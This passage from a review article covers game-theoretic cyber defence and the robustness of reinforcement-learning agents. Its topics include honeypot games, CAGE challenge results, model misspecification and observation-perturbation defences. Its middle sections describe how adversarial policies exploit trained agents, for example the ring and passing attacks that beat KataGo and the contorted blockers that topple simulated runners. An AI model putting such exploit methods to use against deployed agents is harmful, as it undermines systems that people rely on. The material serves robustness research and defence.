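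If the route avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends. If the attacker runs into the honeypot, it incurs a penalty and the defender learns that the attacker was there. The attacker keeps the machines it has taken, and both players choose again, with the defender able to move the honeypot. The attacker tries to keep its total cost low, while the defender tries to raise it. In the experiments, a link from machine 1 to machine 5 had a cost of 4 for the attacker, or 20 if the honeypot was on it.

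With 17 machines, a full belief would contain 32,769 probabilities. Horák and colleagues keep only one per machine, the chance that the attacker controls it.

This compression discards information about which machines tend to be compromised together. Suppose that machines A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of being compromised, and that reaching the target costs the attacker 1 from either machine but 5 from its starting point. The compressed belief is the same whether the attacker always controls exactly one machine or has an equal chance of controlling both or neither, but the attacker's average cost is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

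The algorithm lets the attacker choose whichever full belief is best for it among those that fit the compressed one. In the example, the algorithm would use a cost of 1. Horák and colleagues prove that the resulting value is never higher than the true value of the game, so it never overstates the defender's position. But they have no general bound on how far below the true value it may be.

Horák and colleagues measured the loss on networks of 5 to 10 machines, using 100 random networks of each size, and it never exceeded about 1 per cent. The uncompressed method ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines, so they could not make the same check on the larger networks, which had up to 17. The convergence proof for HSVI requires discounting, which this game does not have, but they expect the algorithm to converge because the game must end after finitely many steps.

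### Missions and neural perception

An autonomous system may have to pursue a goal while defending itself. *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy* (Ahmadi et al., 2020) combines mission planning and cyber-defence in a single POSG. Both the system and the attacker have imperfect information, so an exact solution would have to consider their joint histories.

Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by giving each player a finite memory, which can be pictured as a fixed number of internal notes. The player chooses its action according to the current note and may switch to another after each observation. With three notes and two possible observations, a deterministic player needs only six switching rules, however long the game lasts.

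The resulting strategies are suboptimal, and a strategy that does well against an attacker with a small memory may do worse against one who remembers more. Ahmadi and colleagues did the work at the California Institute of Technology and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory under a NASA contract. They describe an experimental testbed for the approach and say the project is ongoing.

A robot's observations may also come from a neural network, such as one that labels camera images. *HSVI-based online minimax strategies for partially observable stochastic games with neural perception mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) extends one-sided games to this case. The state can vary continuously, and a neural network turns it into the less-informed player's observation.

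The method computes bounds with a version of HSVI before play begins, then solves one linear program for each player at every step. The resulting strategies provably come within ε of the game's value. Because the model includes the network, this guarantee already covers the network's ordinary mistakes.

### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which programs defend a simulated computer network. The second, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three subnets. The attacker must move from the users' machines through the enterprise subnet to a critical server. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the defender sees four bits of information about each machine.

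CAGE 2 comes with two scripted attackers. B-line heads for the critical server by the shortest route, while Meander explores each subnet before moving on. Because the scripts are fixed, *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) can treat the challenge as a POMDP. A strategy that is optimal in this model may do badly against any other attacker.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a faster version of CAGE 2. They trained defenders against one or both attackers, then tested them against each attacker. The best possible score is 0.

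| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained against both attackers avoids the worst result in the table, but its lowest score is about the same as that of the defender trained only against Meander. An equilibrium method would try to raise the lowest score over all attacker strategies, including unscripted ones.

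Small changes to the rules can also worsen a defender's score. When McFadden and colleagues trained a defender to move before the attacker and then reversed the order, its score fell from −17.2 to −72.7. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) found in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a minor, realistic change to CAGE 2 worsened an established defender's score by 1,982 per cent in the worst case.

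CAGE 4 has a larger network and a team of defending agents, but its standard attacker is again a script. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reproduced the published scores of two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and analysed their components. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, even if the agent is too busy to carry it out. This penalty, which the official reward tables do not list, accounts for 41 per cent of KEEP's losses and about four-fifths of the gap between the two defenders. Chance can also make two runs of the same defender on the same 100 scenarios differ by almost 15 points, while fewer than 5 points separate the top two entries on the leaderboard.

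Rice and colleagues then adjusted the script by hand so that the attacker gained control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write attack strategies against particular defenders. Four CAGE 4 defenders performed on average 628 per cent worse against these strategies than against the standard script. The defender H-MARL Expert lost 850 points, only slightly more than it lost against the attacker that Rice and colleagues had adjusted by hand. Much of its weakness therefore seems easy to find by testing it against attackers other than the standard script.

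Masukawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a more conventional attacker, which chooses one action at a time. It worsened the defenders' performance by only 36 per cent on average, and against one defender it did less damage than the script. Testing only with this attacker would have made the defenders seem much safer than they are.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Companies instead automate some responses with *playbooks*, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known sign of attack appears.

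## How can a deployed agent lose its equilibrium guarantee?

The defenders in the CAGE challenges trained against scripted attackers, so they had no guarantee of a good result against any others. An equilibrium strategy does have a guarantee, but only for the modeled game. The guarantee carries over to a real network only if the model includes everything the attacker can do, has the right probabilities and counts the defender's own losses. The agent also has to play the exact equilibrium strategy, and a trained neural network usually plays an approximation of unknown quality.

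The two-server game shows how much an agent can lose from each of these failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the intruder chooses where it starts. A defender who tosses a fair coin before every inspection still guarantees itself 10/11, or about 0.909.

### Wrong probabilities and rewards

Suppose an inspection of the right server finds the intruder only half the time, although the model says that it always does. Each inspection then succeeds with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the defender's expected payoff is

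0.25 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.769.

The defender gets less than the model guaranteed, but its strategy is still optimal. An intruder who chooses moves by coin toss limits every defender to 0.769, so knowing about the fault would not have helped.

An uneven fault also makes the strategy suboptimal. If inspections of R fail half the time and inspections of L always work, the intruder can stay on R, and the coin-tossing defender again gets 0.769. A defender who knew about the fault would inspect R twice as often as L. Each inspection would then succeed with probability 1/3 wherever the intruder was, raising the guarantee to 0.833.

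Errors in the rewards have a simple bound. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward in the model, and suppose the two never differ by more than η. The rewards at step t have weight γᵗ, so for any pair of strategies

|V(π₁, π₂) − V̂(π₁, π₂)| ≤ η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ)

where V̂ is the expected total in the model. The inequality covers every attacker strategy, including the best response, so the defender's real guarantee is at most η/(1 − γ) below the modelled one. The value of the real game may also lie up to η/(1 − γ) above the modelled value. The defender's exploitability in the real game can therefore reach 2η/(1 − γ).

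With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step lowers the guarantee by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, it may lower it by 1, which would eliminate the whole guarantee in a game with value 0.909. The actual loss is often much smaller. If each inspection reduces the defender's payoff by 0.01 and the model omits this, the coin-tossing defender loses only about 0.018, because it usually catches the intruder early and then has no further inspection losses.

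A similar argument applies to errors in the probabilities. We can play the real and modelled games side by side, sharing random draws so that they diverge at each step with probability at most τ. In the two-server game only one capture can happen, so a divergence at step t changes the payoff by at most γᵗ, and the total error is at most τ/(1 − γ). If one inspection in 20 fails, this bound is 0.5, while the defender actually loses about 0.009. In a game with payoffs of up to 1 at every step, the bound grows to τ/(1 − γ)², because every payoff after the divergence may differ.

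### An action the model leaves out

Now suppose the network has a third server that the model omits. The intruder goes there and stays. The defender never inspects it, so its guarantee falls from 0.909 to 0. A defender who knew of the server would inspect each of the three with probability 1/3 and secure

(1/3) / (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) ≈ 0.833.

If the intruder still started at random on L or R, the first inspection would catch it half the time, and the coin-tossing defender would keep 0.5 out of a possible 0.875.

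The bounds for wrong probabilities give no useful protection when the model omits a server. They compare two sets of probabilities for the same actions, but the model has no probabilities for moving to a server it does not list.

The opposite mistake does much less damage. A defender who allows for a third server that does not exist wastes a third of its inspections, but it still guarantees 0.833 instead of 0.909. The loss in this example is 0.076, compared with 0.833 for omitting a real attack. A modeller who is unsure whether an attack is possible therefore has a good reason to include it, at least while the game stays small enough to solve.

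A game can omit things less obvious than a server. In Hammar and Stadler's intrusion game, the alert statistics came from a fixed list of attack commands. An attacker who chose commands that trigger fewer alerts would be taking an action that the game leaves out.

### Attackers with other aims

A deployed agent loses its equilibrium guarantee if the rewards in its zero-sum model include the attacker's aims. If the rewards are the defender's own, the guarantee holds even when the attacker wants something other than the defender's loss.

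Suppose that a capture on R is worth 1 to the defender but a capture on L is worth only 0.5, perhaps because L's records are poor and less useful to the investigation. The intruder cares only about how long it stays free. A modeller who uses the intruder's payoffs gets the original two-server game, in which the defender inspects each server with probability 0.5. Against an intruder who stays on L, this strategy earns the defender 0.5 × 0.909 ≈ 0.455. If the modeller uses the defender's payoffs instead, the solution is to inspect L with probability 0.91, which earns 0.495 whatever the intruder does.

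But the intruder in the story only wants to stay free and has no reason to prefer L. If it moves by coin toss, the coin-tossing defender expects 0.68, while the safe defender still gets only 0.495. The safe strategy protects against an intruder who wants to hurt the defender.

Worst-case planning can become useless where agents' interests largely coincide. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives driving as an example of a collaborative game in which even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A car that relies on others to give way can be exploited by a driver who refuses. But a zero-sum model can only produce a policy that plans for drivers who will do anything to cause a collision, and the best such policy may be to stay parked.

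### Letting nature choose the probabilities

One remedy for wrong probabilities is to give the model ranges instead of exact numbers. In a *robust POMDP*, an imaginary opponent called nature chooses probabilities within those ranges to minimise the agent's reward. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn every robust POMDP into a zero-sum POSG between the agent and nature.

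If the defender in the two-server game knows only that inspections succeed with a probability between 0.5 and 1, the worst case is 0.5, which gives a guarantee of 0.769. This guarantee holds for every probability in that range.

The modeller has to decide whether nature may change its mind. Bovy and colleagues illustrate the choice with a delivery drone:

- A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature chooses once.
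- Wind changes during the flight, so nature chooses again at every step.
- A town tries out several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones and then leaves them in place, so nature can experiment first but must eventually commit.

If the agent sees the state, and the range for each state and action is independent of the others, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or repeatedly. Earlier work established this for discounted rewards and finite horizons. Bovy and colleagues proved that it can matter when the state is hidden. In their example, the agent can secure 66⅔ if nature chooses once, but only 65½ if nature chooses anew each time. The agent's best strategy uses memory, and nature does better when it can adjust its choice to what it has observed.

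Whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing can matter much more. In another example, nature sets a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses first, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent gets 150. If it sees the action first, it answers one action with 0.1 and the other with 0.9, and the agent gets 30.

A guarantee against the freer opponent also holds against the more restricted one, so a cautious modeller can assume that nature chooses last and any number of times. This assumption is pessimistic, and in the last example it cuts the guarantee to a fifth. Researchers have not always distinguished between the versions. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods and found one whose problem statement assumes a single fixed but unknown model, but whose algorithm solves the game in which nature chooses repeatedly.

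Bovy and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for every finite horizon, although nature has infinitely many choices and the usual theorems do not apply. They did not settle whether one exists in the discounted game with no last step. Their approach requires the true probabilities to lie inside the ranges the model assumes, and the list of states and actions to be complete. If the model includes only servers L and R, for example, no range of success rates for them will make the defender inspect a third server.

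### Learning the model during play

A defender could instead start with a conjectured model and revise it as evidence comes in, as in the method of Hammar and colleagues. Hammar describes this as an answer to a limitation of his earlier papers, which assumed a perfect model of the network. He considers that assumption unrealistic because attackers and defenders often start with wrong ideas about the infrastructure and about each other.

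Bayes' rule gives a simple version of such an update. Suppose the defender in the two-server game considers two models equally likely, one in which inspections always work and one in which they work half the time. The defender tosses a coin to choose which server to inspect each time, but the intruder is actually on the omitted third server, so every inspection misses. A miss has probability 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second. After ten misses, the second model is about 58 times as likely as the first.

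The defender now wrongly believes that its inspections are unreliable. The best strategy in that model is to keep choosing between L and R by coin toss, so its payoff stays at 0. This is typical when every candidate model is wrong. The probabilities generally settle on the candidate that fits the data best, as Berk showed in the 1960s, but the best fit need not lead to a good strategy.

Adding the right model to the list helps, but slowly. If a third server where the intruder always stays gets 1 per cent of the initial probability, and the rest is split evenly, the third server's probability rises to about 26 per cent after ten misses and about 60 per cent after 15. By then a capture is worth only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21. This kind of learning is more useful to a defender who faces many similar intrusions than to one who faces a single serious attack.

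Learning also assumes that the past helps predict the future. An intruder who knows how the defender learns can behave one way until the defender has drawn its conclusion, then switch. Hammar and colleagues' test on 64 servers did not include such an intruder.

### Flaws that ordinary play does not reveal

Even with a perfect model, an agent may only approximate the optimal strategy. If its errors are small everywhere, the damage is limited. For example, a defender who inspects L with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 guarantees 0.870, because the intruder's best response is to stay on R.

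A large error in a rare situation is harder to notice. A trained defender might choose each inspection by tossing a fair coin, but inspect L forever if its first three inspections are all L. Against an intruder who moves by coin toss, every inspection still succeeds half the time. The defender therefore earns the full 0.909 and would appear to play perfectly in any number of test games against this intruder.

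An intruder who sits on R from the start does better. It survives the first three inspections only if all of them are on L, which happens one time in eight, and then it is safe for good. The defender's payoff drops to

0.5 + 0.225 + 0.101 ≈ 0.826.

Sitting on R works only because of this defender's particular flaw. It is a poor strategy in general, since even a beginner defender who always inspects R would end the game at once.

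Gleave and colleagues found strategies like this for simulated robots. They took neural networks that other researchers had trained for two-player contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The networks had learned by playing against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one network, the *victim*, and used reinforcement learning to train an *adversarial policy* against it. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its inner workings. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim.

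In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker beat the runner 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The normal blocker now won more often, in 78 per cent of games, but the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time. Extra information can never lower the guarantee of a player who uses it optimally. The runner did far better against the adversarial blocker without seeing its position, so it had been using that information badly. Novelty alone does not explain the failure, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of their games.

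The attack did not always work. In sumo, where a wrestler who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots, whose bodies give the adversary fewer joint positions to vary. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an agent is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what it observes.

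Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new adversary, trained in the same way against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. It did so by lying down where the runner would trip over it. Retraining had therefore removed one weakness but left another, although the new attack, unlike the old one, needed physical contact.

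### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were clumsy, and a stronger agent might not have had these weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

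The attackers had *gray-box* access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. They trained a separate adversary network on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing and ending the game too early, when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and was trained with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

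Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the program with this rule in place, and it exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits and the passing rule switched off, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

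If each side plays Black half the time, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo won 2.7 per cent of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability in this setting is at least 47 percentage points. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy, like that of the intruder who sits on R, works against one kind of opponent.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still planning its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players used the same idea against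 several programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The expert, who knew the trick, even won after giving the KataGo bot a head start of nine stones, which is an enormous advantage. The best human player needed help to beat a later version by ordinary means. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin received a head start of two stones, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest for territory.

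Both players in Go see the whole board, so KataGo's failure comes from its training and not from partial observation. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo's training covers only a tiny part of the game, and an agent that plays mostly against copies of itself may never reach the positions in which it errs.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) broke all three defences it tried, even though Go should be a good setting for building a robust agent. The rules limit what an attacker can do, the program is far stronger than any human, and a novice can learn to avoid the ring attack.

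The first defence came from KataGo's developer. From December 2022, the developer started a small share of training games, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent, from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting programs never lost to the original adversary, but they lost to adversaries that continued training against them. One of these used a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 version with another ring attack.

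The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training the program against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the program. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but it lost to the ninth and to a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of the program.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suspected that this made large rings hard to evaluate. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness.

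| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
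| Nine rounds of training | ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer program had little training. Most of the attack's compute had gone into the original adversary, and adapting that adversary to the transformer program took less compute than training the program itself.

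The defences did make attacks harder. More search helped against some of them, and the fresh adversary in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits. The nine rounds also weakened the program. With equal search, the hardened version lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known, fixed attack takes little compute. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A program might therefore become safe by training on a large enough variety of attacks, if someone finds a faster way to generate them. But the programs generalised poorly. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human, and the defended programs had to learn each variation separately.

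Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the regularised self-play behind DeepNash, but they tested neither. Another suggestion is to let the program keep learning after deployment, so that it can react to someone searching for an exploit. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a system once they have validated it. Freezing an exact equilibrium strategy does no harm, because the defender could publish the strategy without weakening its guarantee. Freezing an approximate one lets the attacker search it for exploits for as long as it wants.

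### Looking for the flaws first

In small games, researchers can check that a strategy leaves almost nothing to exploit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports that a perfect opponent gains only about 0.001 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand against a near-equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. An exact calculation over the whole game supports this figure, so no attacker can do better.

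For larger games, testers have to train attackers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate attacker for each seat at the table against a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. As the program trained, the attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round. This suggests progress, but the figure is again only a lower bound on what the best attacker could win, and KataGo also looked safe until someone trained an adversary that beat it.

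Testers can also search for difficult situations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for varied starting situations in which a given agent fails. It needs no training and makes no assumptions about how the agent works, so it takes less computation than training an adversary. However, a bad situation matters to security only if an opponent can bring it about, and the tester has to determine that separately.

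An agent's measured exploitability also depends on how the tester sets up the attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences and tested each against 432 attackers that tamper with the agent's observations and differ only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on one defence and reuses it on another will therefore often underestimate how exploitable the second defence is.

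## What can an agent do when an adversary alters its observations?

The adversaries that beat KataGo and the simulated robots made only legal moves. In an *observation attack*, the adversary changes what the agent perceives but not the real situation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. If the reported position is slightly wrong, a route that looks safe can lead into a wall.

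They model the attack as a *state-adversarial decision process*. It has the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus a set B(s) for each state s. This set contains every state that the adversary can make the agent perceive when the true state is s. Each step goes as follows:

1. The adversary sees the true state s and picks a perceived state ŝ from B(s).
2. The agent sees ŝ, but not s, and chooses an action a.
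3. The reward and the next state depend on s and a.

In most experiments, a state s is a list of numbers, and B(s) contains every list in which each number is within a fixed limit of the corresponding number in s.

The game between the agent and the attacker is one-sided if the attacker also sees the agent's actions. The extension of HSVI to games where the attacker's options depend on the true state covers this case, but a simulated robot's state may consist of a hundred continuous numbers, which is far more than HSVI can handle.

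### Holding one side fixed

Suppose the agent's policy π is fixed and depends only on what it perceives now. The attacker then faces an ordinary decision process, in which its action is the choice of ŝ. The agent's payoff v(s) under the best attack satisfies

v(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where the sums run over the agent's actions and the next states. As with Shapley's equation, repeated updates converge to the only solution. An attacker who doesn't know the probabilities can learn an attack by ordinary reinforcement learning, and needs no access to the agent's network.

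If the attack is fixed instead, the agent faces a POMDP. The perceived state is its observation, and the attack determines how likely each observation is in each true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both cases on a small grid with traps, where the attacker can shift the agent's perceived position by one cell. The attack repeatedly sent an agent into a trap, even though its policy was optimal for the unattacked grid. A POMDP solver then found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against the same attack, though the attacker could respond by changing it.

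### No memoryless policy is best everywhere

An example from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper has three states in a circle. The agent can stay or move on to the next state. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other. We assume the agent does not see its rewards.

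| Policy under attack | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Without an attack, the policy of moving on from state 1 and staying in the other states earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state. The other policies ignore the agent's observations, so the attack does not affect them.

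A memoryless policy can earn 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it stays no matter which state it perceives. If it might move on after perceiving state 1, for example, the adversary would show it state 1. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where choosing by coin toss earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best in all three states.

This is normal for a one-sided game. Each row of the table is an alpha-vector, and the best one depends on the initial belief. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier result that some policy does maximise the expected reward under attack if the probabilities of the starting states are known.

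Memory also lets the agent guarantee more. Suppose it picks zero, one or two with equal probability, moves on that many times and then stays for good. This plan requires the agent to remember how often it has moved. It expects about 66 from every starting state, whereas no memoryless policy can guarantee more than about 61 from all three.

### How hard is it to find the best defence?

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can change the true state, the agent's action or its reward, as well as its observations. It splits each step into five turns, one for the agent's action and one for each kind of attack. The result is a *partially observable turn-based game*, a POSG in which one player moves at a time. Each turn has a discount factor of γ^(1/5), so a full step is discounted by γ. If the attacker wants only to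 harm the agent, the game is zero-sum and an equilibrium strategy for the agent is an optimal defence. In general, that strategy depends on the agent's history.

An attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time. Finding or even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, even if both players are limited to memoryless policies. The proof turns a POMDP into a defence problem in which the attacker has no choices, because it can show the agent only one perceived state for each true state, the one the POMDP would have produced.

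The problem becomes tractable if the agent sees the true state and the attacker cannot change what it perceives. Suppose the attacker can replace action a in state s with any action a† from a set B(s, a). For a game with a last step, one can work backwards:

v_t(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(s, a) of [ r(s, a†) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a†) v_{t+1}(s′) ]

The attacker sees the agent's action before replacing it, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, and a computer can try every pair of actions. McMahan and colleagues also give polynomial-time methods for zero-sum games with no last step, and for finite games in which the attacker has other aims. If the attacker can alter rewards, these methods work only if the rewards take finitely many values.

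In the paper's grid example, an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal. It gains 1 point for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored corners of the grid. An agent on the best ordinary route scores 3 without an attack, −100 if the attacker alters its observations, and −160 if the attacker replaces its actions. The defended agent walks between the two corners and still scores 3 because this safe route is the same length as the ordinary one.

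### Smoothing the policy

Researchers have looked for approximate defences for agents controlled by neural networks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) recounts that early defences trained the agent on perturbed observations, for instance by adding them to its stored experience. This often made the agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tried it in Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. An agent attacked on half of its training steps earned a reward of 174 when tested without any attack, compared with 3,168 for an agent trained normally.

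Their own defence, published in 2020, penalises the agent during training if a permitted change in what it perceives would change its action probabilities much. A bound on the damage motivates the penalty:

loss from the best attack ≤ 2RD / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the size of the largest reward. D measures how much the attack changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, averaged over the states the agent visits, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) made a small correction to the constant in the original bound. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction raises the multiplier of D from 19,802 to 20,000.

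The bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no attack can reduce the agent's discounted return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.005. It gives a reason to smooth the policy, but it seldom provides a useful guarantee.

Bounding the network's outputs over all of B(s) sometimes gives a stronger guarantee for an individual action, a proof that no permitted change would alter the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues did this for Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range. An attack cut an ordinary agent's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. The smoothed agent still scored 21, and the proof covered every action in the test games, so no permitted attack could have changed those scores.

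In Road Runner, the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of actions. The smoothed agent scored about 44,700 in tests both with and without an attack, but this score was not guaranteed. If an attack changes a single action, the game may reach screens that nobody has checked, and for most tasks the researchers could not certify a total reward.

### Training against a learned attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that trains the agent and the attacker in turn, as the nine-round defence for Go did. They also gave the agent a network with memory, because an agent facing a fixed attack is in a POMDP.

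The table compares this method with smoothing on simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. Each entry gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest attack found. The limit applies to each number in the robot's rescaled observation.

| Task and limit | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Learned attacker, memory and smoothing (2021) | Best of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
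| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 | 2,617 → 1,487 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 | 4,983 → 4,802 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 | not tested |

Memory alone did not help. On HalfCheetah, an agent with memory but ordinary training fell to a reward of −886, which means that the attacker made the robot run backwards. Training against a learned attacker raised the reward to 2,485, and adding smoothing raised it to 4,806.

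Andam and colleagues (2026) return to smoothing without memory or a learned attacker in training. Earlier methods fix the weight of the smoothing penalty in advance. Theirs sets a tolerable loss, such as 20 per cent of the agent's reward, and raises the weight whenever the estimated loss exceeds it. This does not guarantee that the actual loss stays within the limit. On Hopper, the best agent lost 43 per cent under attack with a tolerance of 20 per cent.

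To test each agent, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings. The tests took about 33,000 processor-hours, not counting the agents' own training. On Walker2d, the score of an agent trained with the older smoothing penalty fell from 6,129 to 401, while the smoothed agent in the 2021 tests had kept 2,908. The two tests used different agents and different attackers, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two results is due to the stronger testing.

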